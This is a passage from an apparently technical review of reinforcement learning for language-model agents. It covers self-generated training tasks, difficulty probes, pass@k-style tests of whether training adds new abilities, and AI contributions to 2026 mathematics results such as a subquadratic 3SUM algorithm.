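The proposer's reward may also contribute, because it is highest when the solver's answers never match the true output. Once the solver's answers agree with each other but are wrong, the proposer gets the maximum reward for continuing to write tasks that produce them. The experiments don't separate these explanations. The paradox concerns speed rather than final results, since both Python runs ended near zero, and in the artificial language the run with the grounded proposer finished at 38%, compared with 18% for the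 other. The same combination of rewards worked well with the filter on, so good tasks should be paired with a solver reward that doesn't depend on the true output only if a filter is in place.

### The cost of measuring difficulty

To reward a proposer for difficulty, the system has to run the solver several times on every candidate task. If a training step produces 128 candidate bugs and the solver makes eight 20-minute attempts at each, a single update of the proposer takes about 340 hours of rollout time before the solver has trained on anything.

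Wolf and colleagues pay most of this cost once, in advance, with a method called PROPEL:

1. The untrained proposer writes a pool of tasks, and the solver attempts each several times.
2. A small classifier, called a probe, learns to predict which tasks fall in a target range of success rates. Its input is the internal activity of a frozen copy of a language model as it reads the task.
3. During training, each valid task earns the probe's score, and the solver does not run at all.
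4. After training, the solver attempts new tasks to measure their real difficulty.

For programming puzzles, Wolf and colleagues aimed for tasks that the solver completes in one to three of eight attempts, a range they take from self-play SWE-RL. Using the probe raised the share of tasks in that range from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver. Running the solver during training instead raised the share only to 14.0% and took 53,664 attempts, compared with 22,592 for the probe.

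The probe's prediction works better than the measurement it imitates, even though the probes were only 59% to 66% accurate on balanced data, where guessing would give 50%. A likely reason is that the measured reward is sparse. If one task in ten earns it, a group of eight contains no rewarded task 43% of the time, and the proposer learns nothing from that group. The probe gives every valid task a graded score, so almost every group produces a gradient.

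For software repair, Qwen3.5-27B both wrote the bugs and tried to fix them. In repositories it had not trained on, the share of bugs it solved once or twice in three attempts rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, though the share of bugs that were valid fell from 84% to 75%. These results come from one run. Wolf and colleagues did not train a solver on the bugs, so it is unclear how much an agent would learn from them. As a solver improves, the probe's labels would go out of date and someone would have to collect new ones.

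The jump in sorting puzzles described above came from optimising against a single probe. Using the lower score of two probes only reduced the share of sorting puzzles from 74% to 69%, and the share of well-matched tasks fell to 17.3%.

### Where new tasks come from

A proposer faces the same exploration problem as a solver, because it can earn a reward only for tasks it has written. The bug example shows that a model can write tasks it can't reliably solve, but it doesn't establish whether a model can write tasks unlike those it usually writes.

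Yu and colleagues measured these habits directly. They had several models write 1,000 questions each and calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. Without examples to work from, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 wrote the most varied questions, scoring 12.0 and 11.1. A collection of 175 existing seed instructions scored 20.0, and the questions a model wrote by drawing on that whole collection scored 29.1. The outside material more than doubled the variety, and the model added some of its own. The score measures differences in meaning, which need not correspond to different skills.

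*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines outside structure with the model's own inventions. A skill is a package of rules, hints, examples and checking code for one kind of task. In each of five rounds, half the training tasks come from skills and half from a proposer working without them. The original base model then turns promising tasks made without skills into about 20 new skills per round. The system retires skills whose tasks have become too easy or too hard to teach much.

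The table gives average scores on two tool-calling benchmarks. In the unguided version, the proposer has no skills and a filter removes bad tasks afterwards:

| Model | Before training | Unguided | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 60.2% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | 71.0% | 72.2% |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 57.2% | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 22.2% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
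| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 20.8% | 63.6% |

Ministral-3-8B shows the value of outside structure most clearly. It could not write valid tasks unaided, so the unguided loop had no valid tasks to train it on. Unguided proposers also failed to produce a usable supply of logic puzzles. The size of Ministral's gain is weaker evidence of new abilities, because Huang and colleagues attribute its low starting score to its failure to follow the required format.

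For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, more of the gain came from the model's own work. With a fixed starting library, it scored 64.4%, about the same as with no skills. The remaining 2.3 points came from refining, retiring and adding skills, which the model did without help from a stronger one. Training on tasks from skills alone also did worse than training on the mixture. A fixed library can therefore restrict a model to familiar patterns, as its own habits do, but the model can extend the library with patterns it finds through exploration.

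It is less clear how far self-generated tasks can extend a model's abilities. For tool calling, the filter keeps a task only if the solver's most common answer matches the proposer's. This guards against wrong answer keys, but it also excludes any task on which the model usually makes the same mistake, and most tasks that it almost never solves. On logic puzzles, where a program checks the answers, Ministral-3-14B improved from 14.9% to 50.2% on the smallest size but stayed at 0.2% on the second-largest. *Tool-R0* likewise gives no difficulty reward for a task that the solver fails in all eight attempts. These rules make sense for producing a learning signal, but they keep the loop close to tasks that the base model can already solve at least occasionally.

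The systems that claim to start from nothing also get variety from people. In *Tool-R0*, a user-defined distribution sets the subject of each task, the number of tools and the number of calls, because otherwise the proposer would keep producing a few likely patterns. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that people still supply the goals, initial data, tools and environments even when a model writes every training task.

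On this evidence, a model can recombine what it knows into harder tasks, which is enough for several rounds of improvement. To keep producing novel tasks, it seems to need material it did not write. An environment is the strongest source because it can return results the model did not predict, and the proposer can build tasks on them. Documents and skill libraries broaden the range of subjects but don't by themselves show whether a task is possible. This ranking is tentative for long agent tasks, because no study here compares the sources using the same model and amount of computation, and most of the test tasks are short.

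The warning signs that a proposer needs new material are a falling share of proposals that enter the training pool and a rising share on the most common topic. Loosening the filter at that point is the wrong response, because in Pu, Weng and colleagues' runs it did not bring in more useful tasks until training had already collapsed. They recommend periodically adding tasks from outside instead.

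## Testing whether training produced a new ability

A trained agent that succeeds more often than its base model may have learned to solve tasks the base model can't, or it may just be more reliable on tasks the base model already solved occasionally. A rise in the average success rate from 30% to 60% could have either explanation.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, average success on the training problems rose from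 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. On the 2024 AIME contest, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new ones. To check that the base models weren't just guessing, they read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. In contrast, a model trained to imitate reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

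Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change their result. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes the main opposing evidence, a 2025 paper on a method called ProRL. That paper argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead of the base model. Yue and colleagues also suggested that their result might not hold for agents, since an environment can supply information the model lacks.

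### The test, step by step

A developer can test a trained agent against its base model as follows:

1. Choose tasks that neither model has trained on, and fix the prompt, tools and scoring before looking at any results.
2. Give both models the same number of independent attempts at every task, under each of several turn limits.
3. Plot the share of tasks solved at least once against both the number of attempts and the turn limit.
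4. At the largest budget, count the tasks that only the trained model solves and the tasks that only the base model solves.
5. Run new attempts with both models on the tasks in those two groups.

The metric to plot in step 3 is pass@(k,T), which Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* It is pass@k with each attempt limited to T turns. The unbiased estimator for pass@k still applies if c counts only the attempts that succeed within T turns.

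The turn limit needs its own axis because more attempts can't always make up for fewer turns. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the film and then for the person named in the result. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't find the answer however many attempts it gets, unless it remembers or guesses it.

If the trained model leads at one attempt but the lead disappears as k grows, training has mainly improved reliability. If the lead persists or widens, the trained model solves tasks that the base model doesn't solve in the same number of attempts. A lead that appears only at large T suggests that the trained model makes better use of long interactions. Verma recommends reporting pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and never switching between them to make a result look better.

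Zhai and colleagues define the capability boundary using unlimited attempts. But a language model gives almost any text a nonzero probability, so a useful boundary always depends on the chosen k and T.

They also offer a proof that pass@(k,T) never falls as T rises, since an agent can leave extra turns unused. But in their own results, the base model's single-attempt success rate on one type of question fell from 31.6% with up to two searches to 18.6% with up to five. The proof assumes that a higher limit doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but here it evidently did. The developer should therefore also compare the two models, each at its own best limit.

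### Questions that need a chain of searches

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions from HotPotQA, each of which requires information from two paragraphs. The agent had one tool, a search that returned the best match among ten paragraphs. For half of the 200 training questions, the two searches were independent, as when a question compares two named people. For the other half, the second search depended on the result of the first.

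They trained one copy with GRPO, with groups of eight, a KL penalty and up to five searches per attempt. A second copy learned by imitation from one worked solution to each of the same 200 questions. They then gave each model 64 attempts at 300 test questions. The table shows how many questions each model solved at least once, with up to five searches on the last two types:

| Test questions (100 of each type) | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Gained / lost by reinforcement learning, compared with base |
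|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

On the dependent questions, the trained agent went from slightly behind with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) to level at about four and four percentage points ahead at 64. Yue and colleagues found the opposite trend. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded the agent's capability boundary.

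A sign test shows how surprising a split of five to one would be if training had made no difference. In that case, each question that only one model solved would be equally likely to favour either, like a coin toss. The chance that six tosses split at least as unevenly as five to one, in either direction, is

2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ ≈ 0.22.

A gap this large would therefore appear by chance more than a fifth of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a real gain. The same ratio on twice as many questions, ten to two, would give a probability of about 0.04. Adding the questions with independent searches produces that split, but this is a choice made after seeing the results. On those questions, the base model also did best with a single search, which would halve the trained agent's net gain from four questions to two.

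The comparison with the imitation-trained model is more convincing. Of the ten dependent questions that only one of the two models solved, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine. The sign test gives a p-value of 2 × (10 + 1)/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02. But because there are three pairs of models to compare, a strict correction lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, which the result narrowly misses.

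The nine-to-one split also doesn't show that reinforcement learning went beyond the base model, because the imitation model failed seven questions that the base model could solve and gained only three. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, since both models trained on the same questions. But reinforcement learning used about 16,000 attempts and 55 hours of training, while imitation used 200 scripted solutions and 12 minutes. The scripts were all worded similarly, which may explain why the imitation model tried only about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the base model. The DeepSeek-R1 result suggests that more varied demonstrations might not have this effect.

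Zhai and colleagues also simulated repeating the evaluation by drawing 64 new attempts per question at the measured success rates. On average, the trained agent gained 5.0 dependent questions (95% range 2 to 8) and lost 2.7 (95% range 1 to 5). The ranges overlap, though the paper presents them as evidence that the split isn't noise. The checkpoint from step 850 of 1,000 was only one question ahead of the base model.

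The trained agent's improvement is also puzzling. Training that rewards success should raise the single-attempt rate, but here that rate fell slightly while pass@64 rose. The agent's searches also became more varied, with about 45 different sequences per question. A higher sampling temperature could produce the same pattern without any new ability. Zhai and colleagues tested only one temperature, 0.7, and list testing others among the most important next steps.

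Individual attempts give some support for a real change. On the five questions that only the trained agent solved, the base model usually found the first paragraph and then searched for the wrong thing, while the trained agent copied the name it needed straight into its second search. Neither agent benefited from more than about two searches, so training had not taught the agent to use longer chains of searches. Zhai and colleagues describe the change as a shift in probability among strategies that the base model already had. Such a shift can still let the agent solve new questions, because a strategy that was too rare to succeed in 64 attempts can become common enough to do so.

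### Where the gains come from

Zhu and colleagues tested agents on a wider range of tasks in November 2026, with up to 128 attempts each. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held for three training algorithms, for models from other families, and for Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic command-line tasks.

The lead depended on the turn limit. The table shows the difference in pass@8 between Qwen3-4B trained with ordinary GRPO and its base model, in percentage points:

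| Task | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, a grid puzzle | −1.6 | +6.0 | +9.4 | +10.8 |
| DeepCoder-MT, programming | −4.8 | +4.5 | +8.7 | +10.7 |
| BFCL, tool use | −0.5 | +2.0 | +5.8 | +3.8 |
| InterCode-SQL, database queries | 0.0 | +3.4 | +5.6 | +12.5 |

Some FrozenLake maps are impossible to cross in a quarter of the turns. Zhu and colleagues calculated how many were still possible, and both models crossed far fewer. A developer who tested these agents only with tight turn limits would conclude that training had achieved nothing. BudgetMix, which varies the turn limit during training, removes most of this weakness.

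To find out what had improved, Zhu and colleagues put both versions of Qwen3-4B in the same situations partway through a task and sampled 16 next actions from each version. On FrozenLake they calculated exactly how good each move was, and on the programming tasks they counted the tests each program passed. The trained model chose better actions in 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of programming situations. Its individual actions were no better on average, and perhaps slightly worse.

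The result reversed when the researchers introduced a mistake, either by making a bad move on the agent's behalf or by having a smaller model damage its program. When both models continued from there, the trained model chose the better action about two-thirds of the time on both tasks. It completed 51.3% of the FrozenLake puzzles, compared with 38.6% for the base model, and 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9%. The contrast between the trained model's actions in ordinary situations and after errors is better evidence of improved recovery than these completion rates, because the trained model also completes more tasks when nothing goes wrong.

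Recovering from more mistakes can greatly increase an agent's chance of completing a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent makes a mistake on 10% of them. If it recovers from 30% of its mistakes, it completes the task about once in 1,400 attempts, and 64 attempts have a 4% chance of including a success. If it recovers from 60%, it succeeds about once in 59 attempts, and the chance of a success in 64 attempts rises to 66%, even though its first choice at each step is no better. So on long tasks, a modest gain in reliability at each step can look like a new ability when measured by pass@k.

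Zhu and colleagues' probability measurements are consistent with this. On Terminal-Bench, the base model's average negative log-probability was only slightly higher for the trained model's actions (12.2) than for its own (10.3). But over a complete successful rollout, the trained model assigned its own text a probability about e²²⁸, or 10⁹⁹, times as high as the base model did. The individual steps were plausible for the base model, but it would almost never have produced them in that sequence.

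That ratio shows that the trained model behaves differently over a whole rollout, but only repeated attempts by the base model can show whether it would fail the task. The ratio covers every word the agent wrote, including its reasoning, so small changes in style add up. If the trained model gives each token a 2.3% higher probability than the base model does, the ratio over 10,000 tokens is about e²²⁷. The base model could also solve the same task in a vast number of other ways.

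### Sampling strategies before actions

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) compares trained agents with a much more demanding baseline, the base model sampled until doubling the number of attempts no longer solved any more tasks. On 606 hard programming problems, this took 2,048 attempts, and the base model solved 69% of the problems at least once. The best ordinary training method averaged 64% with a single attempt. Across four environments, no ordinary method solved a larger share of tasks with one attempt than the base model solved with many, and GRPO roughly matched the base model's share when it was also given many attempts.

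Their own method, Strategy-Guided Exploration, changes how the agent explores during training:

1. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy in plain language.
2. It samples the strategy at a high temperature and the action at a lower one. This varies the plan without adding careless errors to the code.
3. In some attempts, the prompt includes a strategy that failed earlier on the same task and asks the model to criticise it and try something else. Other attempts include one that succeeded.

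In one phone-control task, an agent had to use a menu to change a file's type. Ordinary sampling produced 16 taps at slightly different points on the file name. When the agent sampled a strategy before choosing where to tap, the taps landed on several parts of the screen, including the menu.

With a single attempt, the method reached 73% on the programming problems, four points above the base model's ceiling. It also exceeded the ceiling in a household environment, but in phone control and AppWorld it needed repeated attempts to do so. Its success depended on the base model. It barely helped a model with 600 million parameters, presumably because that model couldn't write useful strategies.

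These comparisons used the training tasks, which makes them less conclusive than they look. With 1,024 rollouts per update, 1,000 updates amount to about 1,700 attempts at each programming problem. During training, the model had therefore searched each problem about as thoroughly as the base model did in the comparison, while also learning from its successes and reading the results of failed tests. It could have memorised some of the solutions. On unseen programming problems, Strategy-Guided Exploration raised single-attempt success to 29.2%, compared with 22.0% for GRPO and 13.5% for the base model. But Szot and colleagues don't report how many of those problems the base model could solve in repeated attempts, so the result shows that the skill carried over to unseen problems but doesn't establish that the base model lacked it.

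### CANOPY and the best of four

Pu and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gave their CANOPY agent abilities that the base model cannot reach through repeated sampling. The agent solved 86.9% of AppWorld's standard test tasks in a single run, while the base model solved 58.9% at least once in four attempts. On the harder test set, the figures were 67.6% and 37.7%.

Four attempts are far too few to show that training produced a new ability. The base model's success rate on the standard set rose from 32.4% with one attempt to 58.9% with four, a gain of about 13 points each time the number of attempts doubled. At that pace it would reach 86.9% at about 17 attempts. The gains would probably shrink before then, but nobody knows where the curve levels off, because Pu and colleagues stopped at four. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts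 to catch up with trained models.

The training logs suggest that the curve could have risen further. After about ten updates, there were no more groups in which all 32 attempts failed, so a model only about ten updates past the base could solve nearly every training task at least once in 32 attempts. This is only weak evidence, because these were training tasks and ten updates can change a model considerably.

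The 86.9% also comes from a single run. The average over four runs was 83.2%, which is still 24 points above the base model's best of four. The trained agent solved 93.5% of tasks when given four attempts at each. The margin was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where the trained model averaged 47.9% and the base model's best of four was 43.8%.

The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because an agent can beat four attempts by its base model and still fall short of 2,048 attempts. The training recipes also differed a lot. On AppWorld, Szot and colleagues trained a smaller model than CANOPY's, on only 36 easy tasks and in groups of eight. Running CANOPY's base model 128 or more times on each test task would do more to settle whether training produced a new ability than another training run would.

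Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles are still the strongest evidence that training can take a model beyond what repeated sampling achieves. The base model failed 12,800 times, and the trained model solved every test puzzle.

### Where the comparison can go wrong

With a limited number of attempts, chance alone can make two identical models look different. Suppose two copies of the same model attempt 100 tasks, with a 1% chance of solving each task per attempt. With 64 attempts per task, each copy would solve about 25 tasks that the other didn't. Counting only the trained model's gains would therefore be misleading, so step 4 counts its losses too.

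A single task can also look new by chance. If a model fails all 64 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. If the base model fails all 64, the trained model needs at least six successes for the difference on that task alone to be significant. Step 5 uses new attempts because step 4 picks out tasks on which one model may have been unlucky. Making 1,000 more attempts at each of six disputed tasks takes much less computation than doing so for all 100. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) uses a similar check, splitting the attempts at each problem into two halves of 64. In one case the halves contained 53 and 52 successes, and in another they contained none, so the difference between the two cases was not sampling noise.

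**Lucky guesses.** AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Zhai and colleagues' data show that guessing can also matter a lot for agents. Without searching, the imitation-trained model correctly answered 67 of the 100 questions with independent searches within 64 attempts, while the base model correctly answered 6. Many of these questions name both possible answers. On the dependent questions, the agent trained with reinforcement learning correctly answered 9 without searching and the base model 3, so part of the agent's lead may come from guessing more readily.

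*Beyond Pass@k* proposes counting a task as solved only if at least a fraction τ of the attempts succeed. This removes most lucky guesses, but a high τ also removes the rare genuine successes that are in dispute. Reading the successful rollouts takes longer but avoids this problem. Lucky guesses are less of a concern for code with thorough tests, since a random program is very unlikely to pass them all.

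**Contamination.** If test tasks leak into the reinforcement learning data, memorised answers look like new abilities. If the tasks were in the pretraining data, the base model may recall solutions it couldn't have worked out, which hides a real gain. Excluding whole repositories from training, as Pu and colleagues did, guards against the first problem. Newly invented tasks, such as the factory puzzles, guard against both.

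**Temperature.** Training usually makes a model's outputs less varied, so the same temperature can suit one model better than the other. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Zhu and colleagues sampled both the trained and base models at a temperature of 0.6 and discarded the least likely tokens, which may have stopped the base models from trying unusual actions. The trained models might lead by less if the base models could sample more freely. The safest approach is to test several temperatures on tasks not used in the comparison and choose the one that gives each model its highest pass@k at the largest k.

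**Unequal budgets.** Base models tend to write longer and less orderly answers than trained models, so the same token limit cuts off more of them. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* reports a comparison on 1,000 problems in which the tightest limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers. Such limits can create or hide a point at which the base model overtakes the trained model. The developer should record how many attempts each model loses to turn and token limits, and raise the limits until those losses are small for both. If the base model works out the right answer but writes it in the wrong format, the developer should also try a clearer prompt before concluding that the task is beyond the model's ability.

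## What the limits imply for novel behaviour

Whether training leads to novel behaviour depends on what counts as new. A trained agent can solve tasks that its base model failed in thousands of attempts and still use a method from a first-year textbook.

### Three meanings of "new"

Suppose a trained agent working on the leap-day bug writes a script that tries every date in a century and compares the results with those of a second calendar library. The script is new in a weak sense if the base model would write it once in 10,000 rollouts. It is a new combination of familiar steps if the base model often writes test scripts and uses calendar libraries, but never uses a library to check results in a test script. It would be new in the strongest sense if the method were absent from the training data, but the method is not absent, because programmers have long compared two implementations of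 the same function.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Repeated sampling can show that a behaviour is rare. To show that it is a new combination, researchers have to identify the steps in each rollout. Absence from the pretraining data is the hardest to establish, because the data covers trillions of words and the same idea can appear in different wording. Researchers can be fairly confident that a behaviour is absent only if they generated the training data, invented the type of problem, or chose a problem that nobody had solved.

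The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity that roughly match these meanings. Exploratory creativity means finding unnoticed possibilities within an established way of thinking. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Transformational creativity means changing the way of thinking so that previously impossible ideas become possible. The match is only rough because a method can be absent from the training data and still be a small extension of known ones. Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history, and most experiments on trained models concern only the former.

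### Transfer tests in mathematics and code

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns Boden's scheme into three tests for mathematics. The exploratory test uses harder problems of the same type, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after training on an 8-sided one. The compositional test requires the model to combine two skills it practised separately. In the transformative test, the problems resemble the training problems, but the method that worked in training fails or becomes impractical.

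For example, the model learns to find the roots of a cubic by listing possible fractions and testing each one. It then has to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x = 4, which has no fractional root. Substituting x = t − 2/t makes most of the terms cancel and leaves

t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4,

which is a quadratic equation in t⁵. One solution is t⁵ = 8, which gives x ≈ 0.196. Abraham de Moivre studied equations of this form in the early 18th century, so the base model has probably read about the trick. The test therefore measures whether a model can abandon a method that training rewarded, not whether it can invent one.

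DELTA, the later benchmark that includes the factory puzzles, applies the same three tests to code. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. Each training problem covered one of six skills, such as handling gravity or a moving container.

| Test | OMEGA, Qwen2.5-7B | DELTA, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harder variants | Up 53 points in logic puzzles, 8 in geometry | 50–75% on easy variants, 15–50% on medium, under 10% on hard |
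| Combined skills | Little or no gain in most settings, up to 15 points in the best | 60–70%, up from near zero |
| A different kind of solution | Near zero in most settings | Near zero |

Sun and colleagues suggest that skills were easier to combine in code because a program can merge two modules, while the mathematics problems required a joint line of reasoning. The choice of skills also mattered. In OMEGA's two most successful pairings, replacing one skill with a similar one greatly reduced the gain, and replacing both often removed or reversed it. In the factory puzzles, after training on some basic puzzles, practice on matching colour patterns prepared the model to master the HAS family, which also involves finding patterns, but equally difficult practice on comparing numbers did not.

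Training sometimes made models worse at finding a different kind of solution. In OMEGA, the base model solved about 70% of the matrix-rank problems that required one, which the paper calls transformative. Reinforcement learning raised its success on familiar matrix-rank problems by 56 points but lowered it on the transformative ones by 30. In the one setting where training seemed to help, with a gain of 10 points, the model still used the old method and succeeded only on simple cases.

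DELTA's transformative result is harder to interpret. The test problems include special starting conditions, such as those that make a ball bounce straight up and down forever. A fully general simulator would handle these too, so the failures may come from flaws in the code as well as from a missing idea.

Both studies trained small models briefly, OMEGA on 1,000 problems per setting and DELTA for 300 steps. Their near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence of what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

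### Building procedures from familiar steps

Newer experiments give clearer evidence that reinforcement learning can assemble new combinations. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, generated all of a small model's pretraining data, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model learned rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", one replacement at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more tokens than that.

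The trained model learned to merge steps. For example, it replaced "bae" with "a" directly, which is valid because "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". On the two hardest levels, the base model had failed all 1,024 attempts at each of 32 problems, while the trained model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. However, these problems were hard because of the token limit. With a higher limit, the base model could presumably have solved some of them one rule at a time, so training added a shorter procedure.

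Training on successful rollouts by imitation produced many more invalid replacements. GRPO's comparison between successes and failures helps to explain the difference. Suppose n of G rollouts succeed, and a particular replacement appears in k₊ successes and k₋ failures. Adding up the advantages of the rollouts that contain it gives

√(n(G − n)) × (k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)).

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, and the replacement appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. The bracket is then 1/2 − 5/6 = −1/3, so GRPO makes the replacement less likely, while imitation copies it from the successful rollout that contains it.

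The base model still needed practice in applying the rules in sequence, as well as exposure to them. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the number of reductions in pretraining about the same but made them less likely to follow one another, the merged steps did not emerge reliably.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the token limit but rarely solved larger ones, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, and every success used at least one valid merged step. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a simplification that training had never required. Qwen's pretraining data surely included Boolean algebra, so this is at most evidence of a new combination.

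Other experiments found that training mainly selects among strategies the model already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned only forward reasoning levelled off at about 60% after reinforcement learning, and those that had learned only backward reasoning at about 50%. A model that had learned both improved on every group of problems by choosing between the two strategies, but it did not develop a third. One possible reason the circuit results differed is that the token limit in that work ruled out the familiar method on harder problems, while valid shortcuts were only a few steps away.

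In a larger model, training can narrow the range of strategies for each question while introducing some that the base model seldom uses. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after training on mathematics, using 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

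Sixteen answers from the base model are too few to show that a strategy is new, since a strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them. In one of the clearest examples, 11 of the trained model's 16 programs used binary search and none of the base model's did. But binary search is a standard technique, so it was new only in that it was rare for that question.

### What AlphaZero had that language-model agents lack

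Game-playing systems have moved much further from human habits. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human moves and then improved by playing against itself. In its second game against Lee, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. AlphaZero followed in 2017 and learned without any human games. It was given only the rules, started with random moves, and became stronger than the best existing programs at Go, chess and shogi.

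Self-play in Go avoids the combination-lock problem, which would leave a random player almost no chance of learning anything. Every game has a winner, even when both players move at random. The opponent improves along with the agent, which keeps the success rate near one half, where rewards vary most, so no one has to design a curriculum of tasks of the right difficulty.

AlphaZero also searched ahead, trying many continuations before each move and using the results to choose a better move than its network would have picked unaided. The network then learned to predict the search's choices. This method only works with a fast simulator that follows the rules exactly and can return instantly to any earlier position. For chess, AlphaZero played about 44 million training games, about 170 times the number of rollouts in the CANOPY run. The developers also wanted exactly what the reward measured,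 which was winning, however strange the moves.

Language-model agents have some of these advantages in some fields, most of all in formal mathematics. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, gives an exact verdict, and an agent can return to any point in an unfinished proof. But a theorem, unlike an opponent of equal strength, can be so hard that every attempt fails. Software repair allows resets, but its tests are imperfect and its rollouts are slow. Live services often can't be reset. A proposer that writes tasks for a solver can partly replace the opponent, but only with a reliable filter for those tasks.

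Pretraining compensates for much of this, but it also means that language-model agents begin with human habits, which AlphaZero never had.

### New mathematics in 2026

The strongest evidence that AI systems can produce something no one had produced before comes from mathematics. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had improved on it only by small factors. Computer scientists therefore hypothesized that no algorithm could reduce the exponent below 2, and used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

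Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the 3SUM hypothesis with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered the central algorithm, which the two researchers simplified, strengthened and extended. Claude also verified the main results in Lean. For a billion numbers, the smaller exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The result matters because it also refutes several related hypotheses and gives faster algorithms for many other problems.

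Most of the parts were already in the literature. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM into the problem of computing only some entries of the product of two long, thin matrices. Claude modified a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The new algorithm skips operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success.

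In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) call the approach surprising because researchers usually treat matrix multiplication as a black box and had rarely gained anything by altering its inner workings. They then adapted a technique from 2010 to find a simpler algorithm for 3SUM, and used it to refute a related hypothesis, about sums of k numbers, for every odd k. In Boden's terms, Claude's algorithm looks mainly combinational, though changing how matrix multiplication works internally could be called a change in the way of thinking. Either way, a new combination of familiar steps was enough to overturn a belief on which many experts had based their work.

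In a second case, an internal OpenAI model solved ten more open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. One was parallel repetition for arbitrary quantum games, in which two players who can't communicate but share entangled particles answer a referee's questions. Parallel repetition concerns how quickly their chance of winning every game falls when they play many copies at once. Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he worked on this problem for a couple of years in graduate school, that the resulting papers are among his proudest work, and that the new results "hit home" in a way earlier announcements had not. His account is good evidence that the problem mattered to specialists, but classifying the method as a combination or a transformation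 would take a close reading of the proof.

These results show that AI systems can produce new mathematics, but not how much reinforcement learning contributed. The model could have learned the contents of the papers by Coppersmith and Schönhage during pretraining. Reinforcement learning could have taught it to pursue a long argument and check its own work. Search at the time of use could have tried thousands of approaches until one succeeded.

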